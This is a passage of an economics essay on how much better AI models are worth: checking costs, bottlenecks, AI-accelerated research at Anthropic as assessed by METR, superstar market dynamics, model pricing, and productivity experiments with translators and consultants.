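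Catalini and colleagues warn that a second AI used to check the first may share its blind spots if both were trained on similar material, and so approve exactly the mistakes the first makes. The checking would then look cheap and thorough while more bad work got through. Their model includes this as a penalty of unspecified size, so a firm has to test how much an AI checker helps, ideally on jobs with mistakes it already knows about.

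Hiring better checkers may not solve the problem either. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, an expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but if she earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. In the simplest version of their model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend practicing, through ordinary work or simulations. If AI removes half of that practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much at the same wage. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their account, but it doesn't show whether anyone has become worse at checking.

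When qualified checkers are scarce, their hours limit how much a firm can produce. Someone who works 40 hours a week can do four 10-hour jobs by hand or make 20 two-hour checks of a model's work. Those 20 checks yield about 7 finished jobs with the older model and about 12 with the newer one. Running more copies of either model wouldn't increase the number of finished jobs, because nobody would have time to check the extra work. Even a perfect model would yield only 20 jobs a week if the firm still spent two hours checking each one.

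## Finding the steps that limit the gain

Checking limits what a firm gains from a better model, and so does the work that AI doesn't do. Suppose the 50-step job is part of a 25-hour project, and people spend the other 15 hours on things like interviewing the client's staff and agreeing on a plan. With a 2-hour check, the job takes 5.5 hours of human time with the older model and 3.3 with the newer one, so the project takes 20.5 or 18.3 hours. The upgrade cuts human time by 40% on the job but only 11% on the project.

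Later upgrades would save less. Halving the error rate again, to 0.5% per step, would cut the project to 17.6 hours, and a perfect model would cut it to 17. If the firm then stopped checking, the project would still take 15 hours. It would take less if people used the time they saved to do the remaining steps better, as in Gans and Goldfarb's economic model, and so avoided some rework.

These figures are hours of work, but the client may care more about the delivery date. If a colleague does the other 15 hours in parallel with the AI job, the project takes 15 hours from start to finish with either model.

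To estimate how much time a small gain saves, the firm only needs to know what share of the project's time goes into the part that AI does. With the older model, prompting and checking take up 27% of the hours, so cutting them by 1% shortens the project by 0.27%. After the upgrade they take up 18%, so another 1% cut shortens it by 0.18%. The same percentage cut saves less as AI improves because the part it does takes up a smaller share of the project.

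### Why output can stay bounded

No amount of data analysis can replace an interview, but firms can often use more of one input to make up for having less of another. Economists describe how easily they can do so with the *constant-elasticity production function*. With two inputs, X and Z, output is

Y = (a·X^r + b·Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here a and b are weights that add up to 1, and σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*. If X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Z, a firm that minimizes its costs reduces the ratio of X to Z by about σ percent. A high σ means the firm switches easily. When σ is zero, the firm needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as with the interviews and the data analysis.

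The table starts with one unit of each input and equal weights, so output is 1. It then increases X and leaves Z alone.

| Amount of X | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, r is negative. X^r then shrinks toward zero as X grows, and output approaches b^(1/r)·Z, which depends only on the input that hasn't changed. With σ at 0.5, that is 2Z. (At exactly 1, the formula turns into a product of powers of the inputs, and output has no ceiling.)

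Doubling X (the first row) raises output by 25% to 46% in all four columns, but a hundredfold increase raises it by 35% in one column and thirtyfold in another. A firm that has seen only modest improvements in AI therefore can't easily tell which column it is in.

### Weak links in the economy

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI and economic growth. They found that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since tried to quantify this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and assume an elasticity of 0.3.

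They begin with an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The economic gain depends far more on the elasticity, σ, than on how good the AI is. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and making it infinitely productive would add about 0.9% to the economy if σ is 0.3 and about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, becomes infinitely productive. Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if it is 0.75.

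Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of the past growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that go into it) came from giving more tasks to machines. In their baseline estimate, if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of that growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. This suggests that spreading machines to new tasks mattered much more than improving them at old ones. But Jones and Tonetti got their figures for how fast businesses automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

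Weak links limit the gains from AI, but they may make harm easier. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking a single link can do a lot of damage. A company needs to improve nearly all of its steps before it gains much, whereas someone using AI to hack the financial system may need to break only one part of it.

### Research as a worked case

A cap on returns would matter most in research, since faster research could speed up everything else. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that people talk about "the marginal returns to intelligence" and work out what becomes the limiting factor when intelligence is very high. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies this question by modeling a laboratory with a fixed budget. Machines do some of the research tasks and people do the rest,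 and the laboratory divides its money to make the fastest progress.

For a small gain, his result has the same form as the rule for the 25-hour project. Making machines 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% times their share of the research budget. Labor accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so the speedup is at most about a third of a percent. If AI accounts for only half of the non-labor spending, and microscopes, buildings and other equipment account for the rest, the speedup is about a sixth of a percent.

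There is a limit to how much more productive machines can speed up research. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a third of the budget going to machines, doubling the machines' productivity makes research 23% faster. Making them 100 times as productive makes research 2.04 times as fast, and making them infinitely productive makes it 2.25 times as fast. If AI is only half of the machinery, infinite productivity at AI's tasks makes research 1.44 times as fast.

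The 2.25 is higher than the 1.5 that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for the same elasticity and share, because the laboratory can shift its spending to people. Once the machines' tasks cost nothing, the freed third of the budget buys 1.5 times as much human research, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. This assumes that the laboratory can hire the extra researchers at the old wage. If every laboratory tried to hire them at once, the gain would be smaller.

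The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over more of the work that people do now. The table shows the ceiling for the same elasticity and budget if machines were infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of research |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up isn't possible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI took over 60% of them, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now to reach that speed-up, but only about 10 times as productive if it took over 80%.

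The elasticity of 0.5 comes from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study compared teams made up of different people, so it is indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve. He also suggests checking whether progress exploded after some important research task became vastly easier. Computers can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up to match. The ceiling should be much higher in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development, where experiments on cells, animals and people take up much of the effort.

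Even a gain with a low ceiling could be worth a great deal. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies living standards by about 15 over 150 years. A speed-up of 1.44 times would raise growth to 2.6% a year, which multiplies living standards by nearly 50 over the same period. But Benjamin Jones expects the long-run effect on growth to be smaller than the initial one, because evidence suggests that new ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

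### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

One would expect the ceiling to be high for the research AI companies do, though they still need computing power for experiments. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI had sped up its work. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times.

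The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

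People at Anthropic feel a much larger effect on their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports informal polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because people voted by adding emoji to a message. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, a bottleneck would produce some gap between individual gains and the company's, because an experiment that someone can now set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

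Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the company's speed to the researchers'. She did not take part in the assessment. Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute. Since only the algorithms have sped up, she reckons that they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1. Progress on algorithms is then proportional to

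√(labor × compute for experiments),

so making it two to three times as fast with labor alone takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

A lower elasticity changes the result completely. At 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labor could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. If AI has sped up progress by more than that, either experiments limit progress less than this elasticity implies, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment. METR's range is too wide to tell whether it has. An overall speed-up of 1.3 times would fit a tight bottleneck, but 3 times would be hard to reconcile with one.

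METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, removed the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment for the most important claim here.

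A small difference in this estimate can affect whether a company crosses a safety threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, the company crosses a threshold when its progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

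### What US productivity figures can show

A doubling at one company may not show up in national statistics. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the nonfarm business sector and 0.3% in manufacturing. Over the whole year to that quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. A 3.6% annual rate adds only about 0.9% in three months, so growth in the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6% a year, and the third-quarter figure alone gives too rosy a picture.

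The figures put a rough limit on how much AI has raised productivity so far. If it had raised output per hour by 5% across the economy in the past year, everything else would have had to lower it by almost 3%, which is unlikely. We can't tell how much of the 2.1% came from AI, because we can't observe the same year without it. In the calculation with σ at 0.5, even infinitely productive software adds only about 2% to output. Spread over ten years, that would be 0.2 percentage points a year, much less than the variation in quarterly growth rates.

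The figures are also consistent with METR's estimate, which concerns how fast one company's models improve at tasks with clear answers. Output per hour changes only after other firms adopt those models and find uses for them. Benjamin Jones adds that the economy has its own bottlenecks on top of those in research, a combination he calls a "double bottleneck". If drug design speeds up and construction doesn't, overall productivity growth depends more on construction.

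### When the last bottleneck goes

So far, the 15 hours that people spend on the rest of the project have stayed fixed, but the main objection to weak-link forecasts is that AI will take over those hours too. If AI does the 10-hour job perfectly and nobody needs to check it, a person who works 40 hours a week can finish 2.7 projects a week. If AI also cuts the other work to 5 hours per project, she can finish 8, and if it cuts that work to one hour, she can finish 40. Each hour that AI removes adds more projects per week than the one before. A firm that could sell any number of projects would therefore gain the most from the last few hours removed, while a firm with a fixed number of clients would gain the same amount from each hour.

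The same thing happens in Jones and Tonetti's formula. With σ at 0.3, machines that are infinitely good at half of the economy, measured by spending, raise output by 35%. At 90% of the economy they multiply output by 2.7, and at 99% by about 7. At 100%, output has no limit.

Economists who stress weak links and people who expect explosive growth can therefore agree on the shape of the curve but disagree about how fast the economy will move along it. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people halved about every 40 years. People still received 58% of income in 2023 because the tasks they do are the scarce ones. In their model, if AI continues this pattern, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as computers have, the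 model gives infinite income around 2060. No real economy could produce infinite income, but the difference between the two results shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed pace of improvement.

Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog, argues that the historical pace is the wrong guide because AI will probably be much more general-purpose than Charles Jones assumes, and will remove the remaining weak links much sooner. A combine harvester could never do a typist's work, but a model that gets better at reasoning may get better at many unrelated tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. AI that works only through a computer can't do the first two, however clever it is, but it is more likely to take over the third.

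Jones and Tonetti simulated one future in which machines eventually do everything, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in between. If automation continues at its historical pace, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so growth statistics won't soon show which future we are heading for.

Within a single occupation the change could come faster, because firms have the most to gain from automating the last task. Imas and his co-author imagine that automating one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm still has to employ someone, but if this is the only task left, the firm saves the entire wage. A reader of their essay concluded that firms may wait until only one task is left and then replace the workers almost overnight, so rising pay wouldn't show that their jobs were secure.

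A firm can get an earlier warning by listing the steps in the 15 hours and trying each new model on them. A model that is no better at data analysis but can conduct half the interviews may be worth more than one that makes no mistakes in the analysis. With the 2-hour check, perfecting the analysis would save only another 1.3 hours per project.

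## Asking whether the best model takes most of the market

With a 2-hour check, moving from the older model to the newer one saves about 2.2 hours of work on each 50-step job, which is worth $109 at $50 an hour. Competition determines how the firm, its clients and the model's developer divide that money. How much the developer can charge depends largely on whether anyone else sells a model nearly as good.

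### Rosen's two conditions

In some markets, a seller who is slightly better than the others earns many times as much. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, Rosen's explanation requires two conditions. First, buyers regard lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, just as several mediocre performances don't add up to one outstanding one. Second, technology lets a few sellers serve the whole market, as recording does for singers.

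A simplified calculation shows how the second condition works. Suppose a ticket costs *v* × *q*, where *q* is the quality of the performance, and a performer who sells *m* tickets has costs of *k* × *m*ᵍ. The exponent *g* is above 1 if large audiences are harder to serve. A performer who picks the most profitable audience size earns an amount proportional to

q^(g/(g − 1)).

If *g* is 2, someone who is 1% better earns 2% more. If *g* is 1.1, she earns 12% more, and someone who is 10% better earns almost three times as much. Earnings are convex in talent in both cases, but much more so when a large audience is cheap to serve.

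As *g* approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the best performer takes the whole market. Her price then depends on her closest rival. If listeners would pay up to $101 to hear her and $100 to hear a rival who sings for almost nothing, she can charge only about $1. So a seller can have nearly all the customers and still earn little from each.

### Chief executives and star researchers

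A chief executive can run only one company at a time, but small differences in ability can still lead to large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), assume that a better executive raises a company's value by some percentage, so the same difference in ability is worth more at a larger company. If one candidate would add 0.01% more than another, she is worth an extra $25 million to a $250 billion company and $2.5 million to a $25 billion one. The largest companies therefore outbid the others for the best executives.

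Gabaix and Landier fitted this model to the 500 largest US companies in 2004. The 250th largest was worth $25 billion, and the median chief executive earned $8.34 million. Having the best executive for a year instead of the 250th best, at the same salary, would raise the 250th largest company's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet in the model the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th, a difference of about $44 million. The largest company, which the model takes to be 250 times as big, gains about $1 billion from having the best executive instead of the 250th best. It can pay her far less than that because it only has to outbid slightly smaller companies.

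The 0.016% comes from pay and company values, not from measured performance, and Gabaix and Landier think that true differences in talent are larger than the ones boards can see. Some evidence supports the link between pay and company size. Both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat's *CEO Pay and Firm Size* reports that company values fell 17% and pay 28% in 2007–2009, then rose 19% and 22% by 2011. But the model doesn't explain why pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970.

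Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies Rosen's idea to the people who build AI models. The best-paid researchers at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about a million dollars a year. One researcher's improvement can reach every user of a model, and a company can't easily replace that researcher with several others, because it has computing power for only a few large experiments. Suppose a company can run ten experiments, and a very good researcher would learn something from two of them, while a star would learn something from three. A second very good researcher may learn only from the same two, in which case the pair would still learn from fewer experiments than the star.

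The gap in pay could therefore be much larger than the gap in ability. Epoch AI notes that an AI system as good as a top researcher might then speed up AI research less than that researcher's salary suggests. But nobody has a good way to measure researchers' ability, and companies may also be paying for trade secrets or management.

### Prizes for coming first

Some rewards depend only on rank. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1% of his time, and Epoch AI points out that most people don't know who came second.

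Suppose a government offers a $100 million contract to whichever of two models makes fewer mistakes on 500 test steps, and tosses a coin if they tie. If both models get 98% of steps right, each developer has an even chance of winning. If one developer raises its model to 99%, it wins about 90% of the time, so its expected revenue rises from $50 million to $90 million. If the other developer then makes the same improvement, the government gets a better model, but each developer's expected revenue is $50 million again.

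Competition of this kind can lead developers to spend more on a small lead than the lead is worth to everyone else. Epoch AI compares it to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to execute trades slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

### Whether AI models meet the conditions

AI models come close to meeting Rosen's condition about scale. Epoch AI notes that developers often train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. In its simple model of a developer's output,

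output ∝ I × Tᶜ,

where I is the computing power that runs the copies, T is the computing power that trained the model, and *c* measures how well extra training can substitute for extra running. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At that value, a developer that doubles both I and T gets four times the output. This favors large developers, though the substitution works only within limits, and extra output may also push prices down.

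Unlike a recording, an AI model needs chips for every additional user. When chips are scarce, a developer can't serve the whole market even if everyone prefers its model. It would then make sense for the best model to go to the users with the most at stake, much as the best executives go to the largest companies.

Rosen's other condition, that quantity can't replace quality, holds for only some AI work. Suppose that an attempt at the 50-step job costs $10 with the newer model and $1 with the older one, and that a model's chance of success doesn't change from one attempt to the next. The newer model needs an average of 1.65 attempts per finished job, and the older one needs 2.75.

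| How the firm checks each attempt | Cost per finished job, older model | Cost per finished job, newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person spends 2 hours, at $50 an hour | $277 | $182 |
| Software does it for free | $2.75 | $16.50 |

When people have to check the work, the better model is cheaper to use even at ten times the price. When software can do the checking, the firm can buy several poor attempts in place of a good one, so a small lead in quality isn't worth much. (If retries keep failing on the same jobs, the older model looks worse in both rows.)

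### Prices, market shares and switching

The most detailed evidence on what buyers do comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the study on AI chains. The researchers used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. They found that the price of a model about as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. The average price that users paid per token stayed about the same because they moved to better models.

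At any one time, better models cost more. Demirer and colleagues measured quality with an index that combines scores from eight benchmarks, and found that models cost about 3.9% more for each additional point. A model scoring ten points higher would therefore cost almost 50% more. But the index alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices. Whether a model was *open*, meaning its developer had published the trained model so that other companies could run it, mattered much more. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score.

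Despite that discount, open models had only about 25% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, which contradicts the August figure.) These are shares of tokens, not revenue. If every open token cost 87% less than a closed one, 25% of the tokens would bring in about 4% of the revenue. To explain why open models don't have more of the traffic, Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss differences in capability, or that buyers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

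Most buyers don't use the best model either. In December 2025 the top model scored above 70 on the index, but the median token came from a model that scored 44, and about a tenth of tokens came from models above 60. The average score was 51 for programming and 32 for translation. This fits the arithmetic of long tasks, since a program often has many steps that all have to work, while a reader may still be able to follow a translation that has a few clumsy sentences.

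Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter traffic at some point in 2025, but none kept it for long. Anthropic's share peaked at 50%. The ten most popular models in December accounted for around 60% of traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Individual uses were more concentrated than the market as a whole. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of sellers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal sellers. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation approached 8,000, roughly the score for a market split 89% to 11% between two sellers. Translators mostly used weak, cheap models, so one seller can evidently dominate a market without having the best model.

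Buyers adopt new models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model levels off within weeks and that many apps use several models at once. Firms seem less flexible in the Azure data, where more than half used only one model in a given month and most of the others gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. On OpenRouter, each new version of Anthropic's Sonnet drew users mainly from older versions of Sonnet, so such upgrades may protect a developer's revenue more than they increase it.

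Buyers also respond less to price than one might expect. Several companies often host the same open model, and when one cuts its price by 1%, its usage rises by only about 1.1%. If buyers cared only about price, nearly all would move to the cheapest host. But hosts also differ in speed and reliability. The estimate relies on day-to-day changes, so it probably understates how many buyers eventually switch.

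OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers, and larger firms may behave differently. Business spending in 2026 is more concentrated in at least one market, AI coding. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies account for 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding, and that one company's coding assistant has more than half of the market, which leaves less than 20% for the runner-up. One would expect a superstar market in programming, because buyers there use some of the most capable models and a small gain in reliability makes a large difference.

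A lead in one market doesn't carry over to all the others. In an August survey, 162 firms named their main platform for building AI agents, and 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Leads can also reverse. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) describes a shift between OpenAI and Anthropic in spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

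Fast growth may have softened this competition, because a developer can earn more without taking customers from anyone. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from an investor in Anthropic, puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the total a year earlier. Growth may now be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that rate. If that pace is typical, developers will increasingly have to take revenue from each other.

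### How long a lead lasts

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were each the best available model for about a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Since April 2024, the top model has changed more often and led by smaller margins. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

A few months can be a large gap when progress is fast. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 3.6 months behind the best one can handle tasks half as long, a model six months behind about a third as long, and a model a year behind a tenth as long. In the running example, a rival 3.6 months behind the newer model would still be selling the older one.

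If the rival stays 3.6 months behind, the lag matters less over time for jobs of a fixed length. At first, the leader completes 24 percentage points more of the 50-step jobs than the rival. The gap falls to 17 points once both halve their error rates, and to 10 when they halve them again. But a buyer who moves on to longer jobs as models improve will keep seeing a gap of about 24 points.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead itself will shrink. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Better hardware and algorithms increase what both of them get per dollar by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Both developers' losses (the measure of how badly a model predicts text) follow the same formula,

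L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective training compute. The table works out the gap between the two developers from these figures.

| Years since they spent the same | Leader's spending | Gap in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then closes, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending lead. Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only want to run a model to catch up faster. They estimate that a fixed budget per token pays for a model effectively nine times larger each year, until it pays for the best model available.

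Gundlach and colleagues' data give this mixed support. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models at any price. But exam scores have a ceiling, so the gap was bound to close eventually. When the researchers grouped open models by size, as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They call these data inconclusive.

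A small gap in loss can also matter a lot on long tasks. If an answer needs 50 particular tokens in a row, a gap of 0.03 per token makes the leader about 4.5 times as likely to produce it. Gundlach and colleagues find something similar when they require several exam answers to all be right. The more answers they require, the longer the big spender keeps its advantage.

They also explain where their argument may fail. It assumes that developers train models to imitate a fixed body of human text, which leaves less and less to learn. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can teach models skills that the text doesn't contain, so developers may no longer be approaching the same limit. In contests between models, such as games, one model can look for situations the other handles badly, so a slight advantage may decide who wins.

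The assumption that all developers get the same algorithms also matters. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret for a year, the rival's effective compute is permanently 2.8 times smaller, which delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. Secret methods that change the formula, by teaching models things that more compute alone would not, could keep the gap open. Gundlach and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary text prediction than for the training methods behind much of the recent progress. To the extent the argument is right, dangerous abilities will also spread to cheap models.

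### Who keeps the gain

A developer's revenue can be a poor guide to how much good its model does. Suppose two developers split a market of one million jobs a year equally. Each job has 50 steps and sells for $50, and both developers' models get 1% of steps wrong. One developer then cuts its model's error rate to 0.98%. If a check takes a person 2 hours, this saves two minutes of their time per job, worth $1.65. If every buyer switches to the better model, $25 million a year moves from one developer to the other, while users gain a total of $1.65 million.

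The rival could stop this by lowering its price by $1.65, so whether a small lead moves a lot of revenue depends on whether prices adjust. Demirer and colleagues found that list prices for closed models changed in only 1.8% of weeks, or about once a year per model. Large customers may not pay list price, however. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts once customers use up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI has been more flexible. A developer that is sure of its lead can refuse discounts, and a competitor can use them to make up for a slightly worse model.

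The larger upgrade, from a 2% error rate to 1%, is worth $109 per job. If only one developer has the newer model and others sell the older one at cost, that developer can charge up to $109 more per job than the others, and users gain almost nothing. At the current pace of progress, a second developer might catch up in only a few months. Competition can then push the price down toward the cost of running the model, and users keep most of the $109. The total benefit is the same in both cases, so a sharp fall in a developer's profits doesn't mean its model has become less useful.

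Developers can keep some of the gain by charging different users different prices. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes an economic model in which users who gain little from AI switch to cheap open models and those who gain a lot stay with premium ones. The premium developer does best by cutting prices for the users in between, who are the most likely to leave.

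Firms that use AI compete in the same way. The first consulting firm to adopt the newer model can keep the $109 it saves per job or use part of it to undercut its competitors. If a competitor makes a profit of $300 per job and loses clients because it is slow to upgrade, it loses $300 on each lost job, which is more than the $109 the model would have saved. Each firm may therefore be willing to pay more than $109 per job to avoid falling behind, even though clients will probably receive most of the saving once all the firms have upgraded.

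## Checking the estimate against experiments with people who use AI

In the running example, a firm that needs 2 hours to check each job saves $109 per job by upgrading, but that figure depends on assumptions about errors, checking and retries. Researchers can test such an estimate by giving similar people different models and comparing what they produce, but few studies do this. Most compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows what AI is worth in total but is little help in predicting what the next improvement will add.

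### Translators with thirteen models

The best evidence on the effects of better models comes from translation. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators and randomly assigned each one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven. Having a model cut the average time per text by 31%, from 601 seconds to 414. The table shows how results differed among translators with AI when their model had ten times the training compute.

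| Outcome | Effect of ten times the compute | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per text | 12.3% less | 5% to 20% less |
| Grade out of seven | 0.25 points higher | 0.19 to 0.31 points higher |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% more | 4% to 29% more |

I calculated nothing here beyond the usual margins around the published standard errors, which don't appear to allow for each translator doing several texts.

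 The true intervals are therefore probably wider.

These results are loosely comparable to the 50-step job. If halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, the same increase in compute would save a translator roughly 23% of the time. In the 50-step job, halving the errors saves about 1% if a person can spot and redo each wrong step immediately, and 40% if someone has to spend 2 hours checking every attempt. Translators fall between the two, perhaps because they have to read the whole text anyway but can fix a bad sentence without starting again.

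### Consultants, analysts and managers

A second experiment covered more kinds of work and gave weaker results. Merali (2025), in a paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks averaging about 26 minutes, such as revising a report or evaluating contracts. Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% fall in task time (95% interval 0.5% to 15%). But this estimate includes people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one. Among AI users alone, ten times the compute cut task time by 6%, with an interval from 16% less to 6% more. This result is consistent with both the translators' 12% and no effect.

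The paper's largest number, an 81% rise in base earnings per minute from having AI, also needs care. The 81% comes from dividing the gain by $0.69, the intercept in a regression with controls, but people without AI earned $0.98 a minute on average. The simpler comparison in the paper's tables gives 50%. Average time fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. The 50% and 6% figures differ because very fast workers have a large effect on average earnings per minute. If two people each take 26 minutes over a $15 task, they each earn 58 cents a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other 42, their average time is the same, but their earnings per minute average 93 cents.

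Merali uses the 81% and the 8% to project that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. Replacing the 81% with 50% in the same formula gives 14%, and also leaving out the yearly improvement gives 6%.

### Whether the returns are convex

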